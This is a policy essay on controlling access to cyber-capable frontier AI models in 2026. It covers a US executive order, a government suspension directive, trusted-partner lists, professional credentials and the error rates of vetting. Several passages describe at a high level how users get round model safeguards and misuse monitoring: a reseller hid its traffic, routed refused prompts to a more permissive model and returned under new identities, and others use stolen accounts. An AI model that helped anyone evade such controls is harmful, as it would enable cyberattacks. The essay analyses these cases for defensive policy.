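The US government began 2026 with no comparable system for AI, though it did have a testing body inside the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By early May, all five major US developers had agreed to let the centre examine models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The agreements were voluntary and covered the testing of models, not who could use them.

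On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. This one gave them 60 days to do the following:

- Develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, decides which models cross it.
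- Design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
- Use the same framework to choose those trusted partners together with the developers.

Tom's Hardware reported that an abandoned draft had set the period at 90 days rather than 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the cut to reported lobbying. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the general public may have to wait longer.

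Only the part about trusted partners concerns who may use a model, and it is the vaguest part. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the order does not define the term. The threshold is classified, so a developer also has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

The order does adopt the idea of ranking defenders by need. It tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agencies have to rely on existing budgets, and that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

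Two clauses near the end of the order matter when comparing it with the pathogen rules. Under one, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Under the other, the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a company that the government left off the partner list could not sue under it.

### Eighteen days in June

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

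Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, but it kept its other models available. A developer that sells to businesses often doesn't know who the end users are, let alone their nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, treated the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need a way to determine their users' nationality.

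The government then backed down in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that it could release Mythos 5 again, but only to a select group of American companies and agencies. Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the directive, and on 1 July Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. Some allied governments had also lost access, only days after Anthropic offered it to the European Union.

In the same week as the partial release, OpenAI launched the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to only a small group of trusted partners. Chatham House notes that the government reportedly asked for this limit. This time it issued no public order. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI was free to refuse the request or complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the related point that after the directive,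 everyone knew the government could order what it had been asking for.

The directive was a poor test of the case for government vetting, because officials used nationality instead of checking each person. This shut out the foreign engineers who had helped to build the models, and it would have left an American criminal untouched if their account looked clean. The pathogen programme also uses nationality, but only for a short list of countries, and it exempts permanent residents.

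The trigger was also not the kind of issue that governments are best at judging. According to RUSI, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw in the safeguards was, a technical question about a model on which the developer is usually better informed. The two sides began work on a method for rating the severity of such flaws after a meeting at the G7 summit in June, but it would have been more useful if it had been available on 11 June.

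### The trusted partner list

By mid-July the government had apparently moved from blocking models to approving customers. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources, both familiar with the matter, disagreed.

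If the report is right, this was delegated vetting in practice, and it could have been a good use of the government's records. But almost nobody knew how it worked. Days before the order's deadline, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would proceed, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary.

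The administration finished the framework on time, on 1 August, but didn't publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed it was final but gave no details. Officials discussed it with technology companies at the White House on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts cheaper open models.

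In September more than 25 organisations wrote to the White House to ask for the text of its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the letter and notes that only selected companies had seen a preview. Two days after news of the letter broke, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the text (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

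Companies still badly wanted to be on the partner list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and reported that people outside the administration knew little about the programme. Firms couldn't know what to improve in order to qualify, or whether officials had left them out because they found something alarming or because they hadn't thought of them.

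### Where the list and the order stand in December

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public criteria for trusted partners on 9 October, and nothing made public by the start of December appears to have changed that. The order remains in place, and one sentence in it is the only official account of how the government is supposed to choose partners.

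The government's clearest role in individual decisions is now its joint review of applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic's rules for the two lower tiers mention no such review. Either the government's role has shrunk since CNBC's report in July, or part of it isn't public.

In October Trump created a new body that might have taken over the job. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the launch of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Clayton at its head. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members.

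So far the Force has no known role in deciding who may use a model. It has to write a report within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027 if the count began on 4 October. The subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The reported charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

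Clayton's own priorities concern developers more than users. In an interview for MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he talked about how companies should report incidents and insisted that they are responsible for what their products do. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors, set up internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance, all by the end of January. It doesn't mention the partner list.

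The Force could still recommend a vetting system in its report, and a group chaired by the head of national intelligence would have an obvious interest in one. But a recommendation to the president would not change the law.

### Would a statute have prevented this?

In a single summer the US government asked for voluntary cooperation, cut off foreigners' access, restored access for some Americans, lifted the ban and reportedly started approving customer lists. Chatham House called the approach volatile and warned that it confuses markets and weakens security. A supporter of government vetting could answer that none of this happened under a law written for the purpose. The table compares the pathogen programme with the two things the government tried in 2026.

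| | Select Agent Program | Directive of 12 June | Trusted partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statutes on dangerous pathogens | Export control law | Executive order |
| Who is kept out | People who meet a listed condition | All foreign nationals | Anyone not chosen |
| Who decides | Health or agriculture agency, after an FBI check | Commerce Department | Government and developers together |
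| Public criteria | Yes | Nationality only | None |
| Review of a refusal | Written appeal, then federal court | Very limited | None in the order |

The disqualifying conditions in the pathogen rules have barely changed in more than twenty years, under presidents with very different politics. Executive orders are much easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 AI order gave agencies some similar tasks, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

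The Commerce Department's testing centre is also fragile because no statute establishes it. Its new director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days, and Tom's Hardware cites reporting that White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. A director who can lose the job that way would find it hard to tell the White House that a safeguard flaw is minor.

But the directive of 12 June appears to have had a statute behind it. The justification that RUSI quotes, about "emerging and foundational technologies", uses the language of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, gave officials wide discretion under it, and exempted most of their decisions from the usual judicial review. So a statute also has to define who is disqualified and give them a way to challenge the decision.

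Even a good statute wouldn't rule out sudden stops. In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to halt its work on select agents after inspectors found problems, including with its wastewater treatment. The laboratory resumed some work in November and the rest the following March. That interruption was much longer than Anthropic's, but the laboratory knew which rules it had broken and what it had to fix. Anthropic received a letter without details and got its models back through negotiation.

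Any statute would probably leave some of these problems in place, because the US government uses these models as well as controlling access to them. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides went to court. Meanwhile, according to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. The NSA's director also decides which models count as covered, and an agency that wants a capability for its own attacks may not be the best judge of who else should have it.

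Legislators can reduce this conflict by giving the decision to a different department. Congress let health and agriculture officials decide which researchers may work with dangerous pathogens, although the FBI does the checking. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do, and federally funded research centres would independently assess the tests that decide which models are covered. Most of this wouldn't need Congress, so it would deal with the secrecy quickly, but a later president could cancel it just as quickly.

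Most of the volatility of 2026 seems to have come from the improvised use of export controls and private requests. Government vetting can be predictable, and in biology it has been for two decades. But we can't tell from the pathogen programme whether vetting would stay predictable for a technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars, in the middle of a contest with China, because few presidents have ever taken an interest in who may handle botulinum toxin.

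Anthropic, the company with the most reason to complain, asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces its argument. The bills that the Congressional Research Service described in July would do part of this by requiring tests of the models or setting standards for such tests but, as described, would not settle who may use a model that fails.

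## The case for professional bodies and credentialing services

Even if a law settled who may use restricted models, somebody would still have to examine the applicants. Few officials can tell a good penetration test report from a bad one, but people in the trade can. Through their professional bodies, security testers already set exams, keep registers of accredited firms and investigate complaints. If AI developers accepted the decisions of such a body, applicants would have to prove themselves only once, to people who understand their work.

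### How a shared credential would work

Suppose a small testing firm in Leeds wants a model that writes exploits. Under a full credential system, it would go through these steps:

1. A professional body publishes its criteria for an authorised attack tester.
2. The firm applies. The body confirms who owns it, examines its testers, talks to former clients and looks for complaints and convictions.
3. The body issues a credential, a small digital file that states what kind of work the firm may do and until when. A cryptographic signature lets anyone detect a forgery.
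4. The firm presents the file to any developer that accepts it. The developer checks the signature and consults the body's register to see whether the credential is still valid.
5. The developer opens the matching tier, on its own security conditions, and monitors what the firm does.
6. If the developer catches the firm attacking a hospital, it closes the account and sends the evidence to the body. The body withdraws the credential, and every other developer that consults the register shuts the firm out too.

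A professional or credentialing body writes the criteria for access, checks applicants and decides each case. The developer still decides which capabilities to restrict and reviews the usage data, which preserves the main advantage of private gatekeeping. The body also lacks a developer's interest in selling the model and a government's interest in using it for espionage.

The last step, telling other developers why a firm was expelled, is the most valuable and the hardest to set up. Without it, a firm expelled by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI with a clean record. British lenders faced the same problem with fraudsters and created Cifas, a non-profit whose members pool their fraud records. A member can file a case only if the evidence is good enough to take to the police, and a lender that finds a match has to investigate further rather than refuse the customer automatically. AI developers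 would need similar rules because their logs contain customers' confidential code, and because one mistaken report could make an honest firm lose access to every restricted model at once.

### Proof of identity and proof of good standing

Developers already outsource one part of vetting, the identity check. OpenAI uses Persona, a US company that verifies identity documents for other businesses. A typical check of this kind compares a photo of the document with a live picture of the applicant. A match means the applicant is probably the person on the document, but it doesn't show what she does for a living or whether she has a conviction for hacking. Most users finish the Persona step in a few minutes, according to company documentation quoted in a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Cyber authentication failure*, so there is no time to phone a former client.

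Persona has also screened names against sanctions lists for OpenAI, the trade news site Biometric Update reported in 2025. This goes slightly beyond verifying identity, but it catches only people whom a government has already listed.

Passing the identity check therefore doesn't guarantee access. In another forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April describes opening a new account, completing Persona's check and then reading that OpenAI either couldn't verify their identity or considered the account ineligible. This is one unconfirmed complaint, and a technical fault may have caused the rejection. But OpenAI does treat identity verification and access as separate decisions. It can suspend a user's access over an account-security problem while the user stays identity-verified. In deciding what access to give,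 it also weighs risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity for others.

To establish an applicant's good standing, somebody has to verify that she has the skills and job she claims, has a clean record, and answers to a person or body that can punish her.

### What a security credential certifies

CREST mainly accredits firms. Its reviewers examine how a firm delivers its services, its security practices, the competence of its workforce and its governance (CREST, 2025). Accredited firms renew every year and go through a full audit every three years, according to Synack (2026), a US security-testing company that has held the accreditation since 2019.

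Since July, firms have been able to add an optional CREST module on AI. To get it, a firm must let assessors examine whether it uses AI responsibly, both internally and in its testing. The main difference from a voluntary pledge is that the accreditation comes under CREST's complaints and disciplinary procedures, so CREST can act against a firm that breaks the rules, as its chief executive, Nick Benson, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. By September, ten firms in Europe, India and the United States had passed, according to the magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

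This is close to a credential for using dangerous AI, but CREST designed it for the clients of testing firms, who want to know that an AI tool won't leak their data or crash their servers. An AI developer also wants to know that nobody at the firm will use the model to attack a network without permission.

A professional body could extend its rules to cover testers' use of AI, because testers already share some working norms. CREST surveyed 26 firms that imitate specific attackers, mainly to test banks and other financial companies. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) reports that 81% of them had moved beyond experimenting with AI. None of the 11 regulated firms that answered questions about control let AI carry out testing on its own, and 92% of respondents thought a tester needs the client's explicit approval before sending client information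 to an outside AI service. Client approval matters more under the developers' programmes, because a developer that keeps data to watch for misuse may also be storing a bank's confidential information. A body could make both norms conditions of a credential. The survey was small, though, and firms were describing their own behaviour.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, a scheme for firms that test government systems and critical infrastructure. The firms need suitably qualified testers with security clearance. For the usual level of clearance, officials check criminal records, finances and the files of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. CHECK therefore covers a tester's history as well as skill, but only because the state investigates that history. This vetting works badly for people who have spent their lives outside Britain, and a clearance can last for years after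 the last close review.

Individual certificates are even narrower. To earn the OSCP, one of the best known, a candidate gets about a day to break into a set of practice machines and another day to write a report. The exam is a demanding test of skill, but a criminal can pass it as easily as an honest applicant.

Anthropic accepts several credentials as evidence for its Red Team tier. A testing firm can use CREST accreditation, CHECK status or accreditation as a FedRAMP assessor (a firm that audits cloud services for the US government). In-house and government teams can point to testers who hold the OSCP, the similar GPEN or a CREST certificate. Anthropic advises applicants to link to a certification directory or the issuer's page, which speeds up the review, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. So something like step 4 already happens, except that a member of staff follows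 a link instead of software checking a signature. But OpenAI's overview of Daybreak mentions no professional credential, and neither company lets an outside professional body decide an application.

Synack treats credentials much as Anthropic does. Researchers with one of three CREST certificates get faster consideration, but they still go through Synack's own background checks, technical assessments and performance reviews before accessing a customer's systems. Synack's business depends on trusting strangers with other people's networks, and it evidently considers a CREST certificate only part of the evidence it needs.

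### What a biologist can show

Biologists have no equivalent of CREST membership, but many work for an institution with a biosafety committee. US National Institutes of Health guidelines require such a committee at any institution that receives NIH funding for work with engineered DNA. It must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. The committee reviews the planned experiments, the containment they need, the laboratory and staff training.

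A developer would learn more from a committee's approval than from the institutional affiliation that OpenAI asks of biologists, because approval shows that somebody competent has read the project plan. However, committees assess experiments, not the character of the people who do them, and a private company with no federal funding may not have a committee. The guidelines cover making and handling genetic material, so a researcher who only designs sequences on a computer may never need approval, even though AI models help most directly at that stage.

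Genetics also has a working format for digital credentials. Researchers often want to use genetic data from patients that is held by hospitals and universities elsewhere. In 2019 the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, approved a format called the Passport so that researchers wouldn't have to prove their credentials from scratch for every database. A Passport is a bundle of signed statements called visas. One visa may confirm that a researcher works at a certain university, another that she has accepted a set of ethical terms, and a third that a committee has allowed her to use a particular dataset. Each visa records who vouched for the claim and when, and the people who run each database decide which visas to require.

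GA4GH Passports already carry out steps 3 and 4 of the credential system in genomics. The format also allows new kinds of visa, so a biosafety office could in principle vouch that a virologist needs an unrestricted model for a named project. But GA4GH designed Passports to protect patients' privacy, so a researcher with a valid one may be planning work that no biosecurity expert has reviewed.

| Credential | What it certifies | What it leaves unchecked |
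|---|---|---|
| Identity check, such as Persona's | The applicant matches an identity document | Skill, employment and most past conduct |
| CREST accreditation | A firm's methods, data handling, staff competence and governance | The loyalties of individual employees |
| CHECK status | A firm has qualified testers with UK security clearance | What has changed since the clearance |
| OSCP | A person can break into practice systems | Everything except skill |
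| Biosafety committee approval | A laboratory project has suitable containment and trained staff | The researcher's intentions and work done only on a computer |
| GA4GH Passport | Affiliation, research status and permission to use certain data | Whether the research is dangerous |

### Dividing the decision

None of the bodies in the table could do the whole job, so several proposals split it. A government or public standards body would set the standard, an accredited body would check applicants against it, and the developer would enforce the result.

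Britain already has bodies that set professional standards for security testers and assess people against them. The UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, writes the standard of competence and commitment for professional titles and licenses other organisations to assess applicants. CREST became one of them in June 2024. Testers can apply through CREST or a rival, The Cyber Scheme, regardless of where they earned their certificates (CREST, 2024). The government supports the arrangement and has pledged to adopt the Council's standards across its own cyber workforce. An AI developer could use this system simply by deciding that chartered testers qualify for a certain tier of access.

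The differential access framework of 2025 includes a scheme for authorised security researchers that focuses on what the developer does. Filters would block requests for exploits from most users. Trusted researchers, such as those in a bug bounty programme (where companies pay outsiders to report flaws), would have their identity checked when they sign up and would authenticate again whenever they use the advanced features. They might also have to accept more detailed logging. The scheme is meant for potentially tens of thousands of skilled people.

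Its most distinctive element is a legal safe harbour, a promise that someone who takes prescribed precautions won't be liable if things still go wrong. Developers may hesitate to offer exploit-writing tools because they fear lawsuits, so the government would specify which capabilities they may offer and protect them from liability if they keep suitable safeguards in place. Independent researchers who use the tools for security research would also be protected. They already have some protection, because since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But companies can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the policy.

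Anthropic and OpenAI both opened restricted tiers in 2026 without a safe harbour, which partly weakens the argument that developers will hesitate without one. But neither accepts applications from individuals for attack tools, which is consistent with worry about blame. A safe harbour could reduce that worry too much. A developer that is protected from lawsuits as soon as it has seen a valid credential has less reason to watch what the holder does next, so the protection should depend on continued monitoring.

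IAPS, the think tank that employs Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, would give government a supporting role. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, an IAPS paper, proposes that officials supply standard tests of cyber capability, publish guidance on access controls and offer developers incentives to favour important defenders. These measures would make developers' decisions about users better informed and easier to compare, but each company would still make its own decision about an applicant.

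RUSI wants a shared, published standard for access, partly because a government can put pressure on companies one at a time when each has its own criteria. A company in the position Anthropic was in this summer has little leverage to refuse, but it could cite a common standard to support its refusal. Security professionals already have suitable principles, including least privilege (nobody gets more access than the task needs) and time limits on access. A credential can easily apply both by naming a tier and an expiry date.

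Standards bodies are slow, as RUSI concedes. It proposes starting with the minimum, a common vocabulary and published criteria for what makes a partner trusted, and leaving formal standardisation for later. That seems workable, since Anthropic published criteria by itself within six months of launching Glasswing. But one of the venues RUSI suggests is the Frontier Model Forum, which the big AI developers founded. If they write the standard there, developers will still jointly decide who gets access.

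California has considered two bills that would put private AI certifiers and auditors under state oversight. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify that AI models and applications meet safety standards. Certification would help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that also takes reports of misconduct. Both bills concern developers and their auditors, so neither would decide who may use a dangerous capability, but they show one way for a state to supervise private examiners of users.

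Dividing the work among governments, professional bodies and developers can let each one shift the blame. If an approved firm attacks a hospital, the government can say that it only set the standard, the professional body can say that the firm met it, and the developer can say that it accepted a valid credential. Any law that divides the work would also have to specify what each party is responsible for.

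### Skill without good character

In December 2025 two American security professionals pleaded guilty over a series of attacks with the BlackCat ransomware. One had managed responses to cyber attacks at a security company, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Both had the background that a professional body would want to see, so a better exam would not have stopped them.

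Besides setting exams, a professional body can ask for criminal record checks and references, and it hears complaints that never reach a court. The threat of expulsion also has some force if every developer honours the same register. A tester who loses one Anthropic account can probably carry on working, but she may have to change careers if she loses access to every leading model, along with the accreditation her clients look for. That should discourage misuse by people with careers to protect, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence officer, whose career doesn't depend on accreditation.

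A professional body can vet such people no better than a developer can, because it has no secret intelligence either. Anthropic currently leaves much of the personal vetting to employers, by requiring organisations that apply for Red Team Access to attest that they carry out background checks. CHECK has a sounder arrangement, in which the profession tests applicants' skills and the government checks their backgrounds. The same arrangement would suit attack tools, but the background checks would bring back some of the problems of government vetting.

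### Researchers without an employer

Many good security researchers work alone, and so do many people who maintain the open-source software that large companies rely on. Accreditation for firms does not help them, and a scheme that relies on employers to check their staff, control their devices and confirm that each test is authorised does not work for people without an employer.

Independent researchers might gain more from credentials than anyone else. An OSCP can currently help a company's red team get attack tools from Anthropic, but it can't help a freelancer do so. OpenAI says only that some individuals may get access to Daybreak Red as an exception. If developers accepted credentials from individuals, independent researchers could qualify without the right employer or contacts.

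Somebody would still have to take over the employer's duties. Platforms like Synack already do some of this by vetting freelancers and reviewing them regularly. But Synack accepts fewer than 10% of applicants, and a researcher who studies flaws in voting machines for no pay may have little reason to join a commercial platform. A reasonable compromise would be a personal credential with closer monitoring, perhaps with access limited to an isolated environment where the researcher uploads the software she wants to study.

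New firms also face a delay. CREST has a staged route for companies that aren't ready for full accreditation, and expects them to achieve it within two years of the second stage or four years of the first. If open-weight models trail the best ones by only about eight months, a new firm could be accredited long after the capability it wanted had become available to everyone. Developers would have to keep accepting other evidence, as Anthropic does from small firms. Membership also shouldn't be the only way to qualify for access because professions sometimes use their entry rules to keep out competitors.

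### Who pays the examiner

A certifier funded by fees from the people it certifies has a reason to be lenient, and if several certifiers compete, applicants can look for the most lenient one. CREST depends on fees from its member firms. In 2020 someone also published internal notes from NCC Group, a large British testing firm, that appeared to help candidates pass CREST's exams, and CREST had to investigate.

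Changing how examiners are chosen and paid can make their reports much more honest. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some measurements repeated. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution. An access scheme could copy all three changes, with developers paying into the fund.

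Developers can also discipline a lax certifier by refusing to accept its credentials. Browser makers do this to certificate authorities, the companies that website owners pay to vouch for their sites. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from one authority, Entrust, after deciding that it had failed too often to meet the rules. This was practical because website owners had other authorities to choose from. If only one body issues credentials for attack testers, developers can't drop it without cutting off everyone it has approved.

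### One credential, many models

A credential that works everywhere is also more useful to a thief. By posing as an accredited tester, a thief might get access to every developer's models, whereas breaking into an OpenAI account gives access only to OpenAI's.

A copied credential is less useful to a thief who also needs something the holder carries. OpenAI requires physical security keys for individual Daybreak users, which makes copying useless, and doesn't accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. Someone who has lost every key and uses a recovery code must wait 48 hours to regain the account, which gives the real owner time to notice an impostor. If the professional body tied its credential to such a key, a thief would have to steal the key or take over the holder's computer while she is signed in. Short expiry dates would limit how long the thief could use the credential.

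A break-in at the credentialing body itself would be worse. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government, had to replace their certificates in a hurry. After a similar break-in at an AI credentialing body, no developer would be able to tell real testers from false ones. The safe response would be to suspend them all, including anyone in the middle of stopping an attack. Having several issuing bodies would limit the damage, and so would letting each developer keep enough information to recognise its own users without the credential.

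## How well each arrangement can tell legitimate users from dangerous ones

A developer, government or professional body can protect its register perfectly and still approve the wrong people. How often each makes that mistake depends mostly on what it knows about applicants.

### What each gatekeeper knows

Developers hold usage logs, governments hold criminal and intelligence records, and professional bodies know which exams someone passed, who employed them and which clients complained.

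| Dangerous user | Developer | Government | Credentialing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a record | Sees nothing until the misuse starts | Likely to catch, if the conviction is in its own files | Catches only with a record check |
| Thief using an approved account | Best placed, because the account's behaviour changes | Misses | Misses |
| Insider at an approved firm | May notice odd work, unless the firm holds the logs | Misses people with clean records | Hears complaints, usually afterwards |
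| State-backed front company | Misses if the firm behaves normally | Best placed, if its agencies know about the firm | May notice invented clients or a thin history |

Criminals have already posed as penetration testers. In 2018 US prosecutors described how FIN7, a group that stole millions of payment card numbers, recruited hackers through Combi Security, a sham security company whose website listed some of the group's victims as clients. An identity check on Combi's staff might have found nothing wrong, but a professional body could have quickly exposed the company by phoning those clients.

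A state-funded front company could have real offices, competent testers and satisfied customers. Intelligence agencies have the best chance of catching such a firm, but they can be slow. The US government announced in 2024 that Wuhan XRZ, a Chinese technology company, was a front for China's Ministry of State Security. By then, according to prosecutors, the hackers involved had been active for about 14 years. An agency that knows about a front may also prefer to keep watching it rather than have it refused access, because a refusal would warn the firm that it had been discovered.

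Intermediaries can hide the real user. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists, many with both civilian and military affiliations, in a country where Anthropic offers no service. The reseller routed their traffic through the United States and used a channel on which Anthropic kept no data. A classifier still caught one request, and Anthropic traced it and banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities. A developer's advantage in monitoring therefore depends on keeping logs and recognising someone it has already banned. Even in its verification programme, Anthropic exempted some organisations from data retention in October while it finished a system for storing records in customers' own clouds.

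Stolen accounts get past every admission check because their rightful owners already passed them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that criminals use fake sign-ups and hijacked accounts to sell access to AI models at discounts of up to 90%. Okta sells account security, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but an account with attack tools unlocked would presumably be worth more than an ordinary one. The developer is the only gatekeeper likely to notice the theft, for instance when someone uses a hospital's account at 3 a.m. from another continent. Sign-in rules also help, and Anthropic has given members of its Defense tier until 15 December to adopt sign-in methods that a fake login page can't defeat.

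All three arrangements have difficulty identifying dangerous insiders at legitimate organizations. In 2024 KnowBe4, a US company that trains other firms' staff in security, hired a North Korean software engineer who was using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity's real owner had a clean record. The company found out when its monitoring software detected him loading malware onto his work laptop. Anthropic relies on employers' background checks for its Red Team tier, but such checks can fail even at a firm that knows more about deception than most.

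Government records can also lead to wrongful refusals. In 2006 the US attorney general reported that about half of the FBI's arrest records lacked a final outcome, such as a conviction or dropped charges. A hurried official may treat an old arrest as a conviction. Professional bodies tend to wrongly refuse self-taught researchers who never took an exam, and developers may wrongly refuse people whose unusual but honest work resembles an attack.

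### Why most refusals would be mistakes

Malicious applicants are probably rare, so even good vetting results in a surprising number of wrongful refusals.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 20 of them are malicious. Vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

- Of the 20 malicious applicants, the gatekeeper refuses 18 and admits 2.
- Of the 9,980 legitimate applicants, it refuses 499 and admits 9,481.
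- It therefore refuses 517 people, and 499 of those refusals, or about 97%, are mistakes.

The vetting in this example is fairly good. One in 500 applicants is malicious, compared with about 1 in 29 of those refused. But legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by so much that wrongly refusing 5% of them produces far more refusals than the 18 correct ones. For even half of the refusals to be correct, the gatekeeper would have to cut its rate of wrongful refusal from 5% to about 0.18% while still catching as many malicious applicants.

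The gatekeeper turns away about 28 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the tier unlocks. If the tier offers working exploits, preventing one ransomware attack on a hospital could easily justify inconveniencing 28 consultants, who can still use the public version of the model. The same strictness would be much harder to defend for Daybreak Blue, which unlocks very little attack work according to OpenAI's own test. A working appeal process would reduce the 499 legitimate applicants turned away, though it might also let in a few of the 18 malicious ones.

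Monitoring also affects how strict vetting needs to be. Google DeepMind's approach to misuse, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), combines access restrictions, which reduce the number of people who can try to misuse a capability, with monitoring, which detects attempts by those who have it. Suppose the gatekeeper in the example relaxes its vetting, so that it catches only half of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It now admits 10 malicious users and turns away about 100 legitimate ones. If monitoring stops 8 of the 10 before they do serious harm, 2 dangerous users remain, as before, and about 400 more defenders have access.

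This is the developers' best quantitative argument, but it depends on monitoring that stops 80% of malicious users in time. Closing an account after someone has downloaded a list of unpatched flaws doesn't prevent him from exploiting them six months later. Monitoring also produces false alarms, and closing a defender's account by mistake in the middle of an investigation may do more damage than refusing access at the start.

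### Five developers or one shared credential

The example so far has one gatekeeper. Suppose instead that five developers offer comparable models, that everyone applies to all five, and that each developer has the same error rates as before. The developers can either vet applicants independently or all accept one credential from a shared examiner.

If five developers vet applicants independently and each catches a malicious applicant 90% of the time, all five catch him about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so he gets access to at least one model 41% of the time. With a shared credential, he succeeds only 10% of the time, but he then gets access to all five models. Under both arrangements, he obtains an average of 0.5 models (5 × 0.1).

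| | Five independent decisions | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicant gets at least one model | 41% | 10% |
| Models a malicious applicant gets, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate applicant gets no model | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |
| Legitimate applicant misses at least one model | 23% | 5% |

If one good model is enough for an attack, the shared credential is safer, because only 2 of the 20 malicious applicants get a model with it, compared with about 8 under independent vetting. But access to several models has some value to an attacker. The reseller in the Hindustan Times report had built a system that automatically sent prompts to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude refused them.

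Legitimate applicants fare much worse with the shared credential. It shuts 499 of the 9,980 out of all five developers' models, while independent vetting shuts out practically none, because at least one developer almost always approves them. The credential keeps out about 6 more malicious applicants than independent vetting does, but excludes about 80 legitimate ones for each. A shared examiner could improve on this by spending the money that five developers would otherwise spend on examining the same people, but only if the extra effort made its decisions more accurate.

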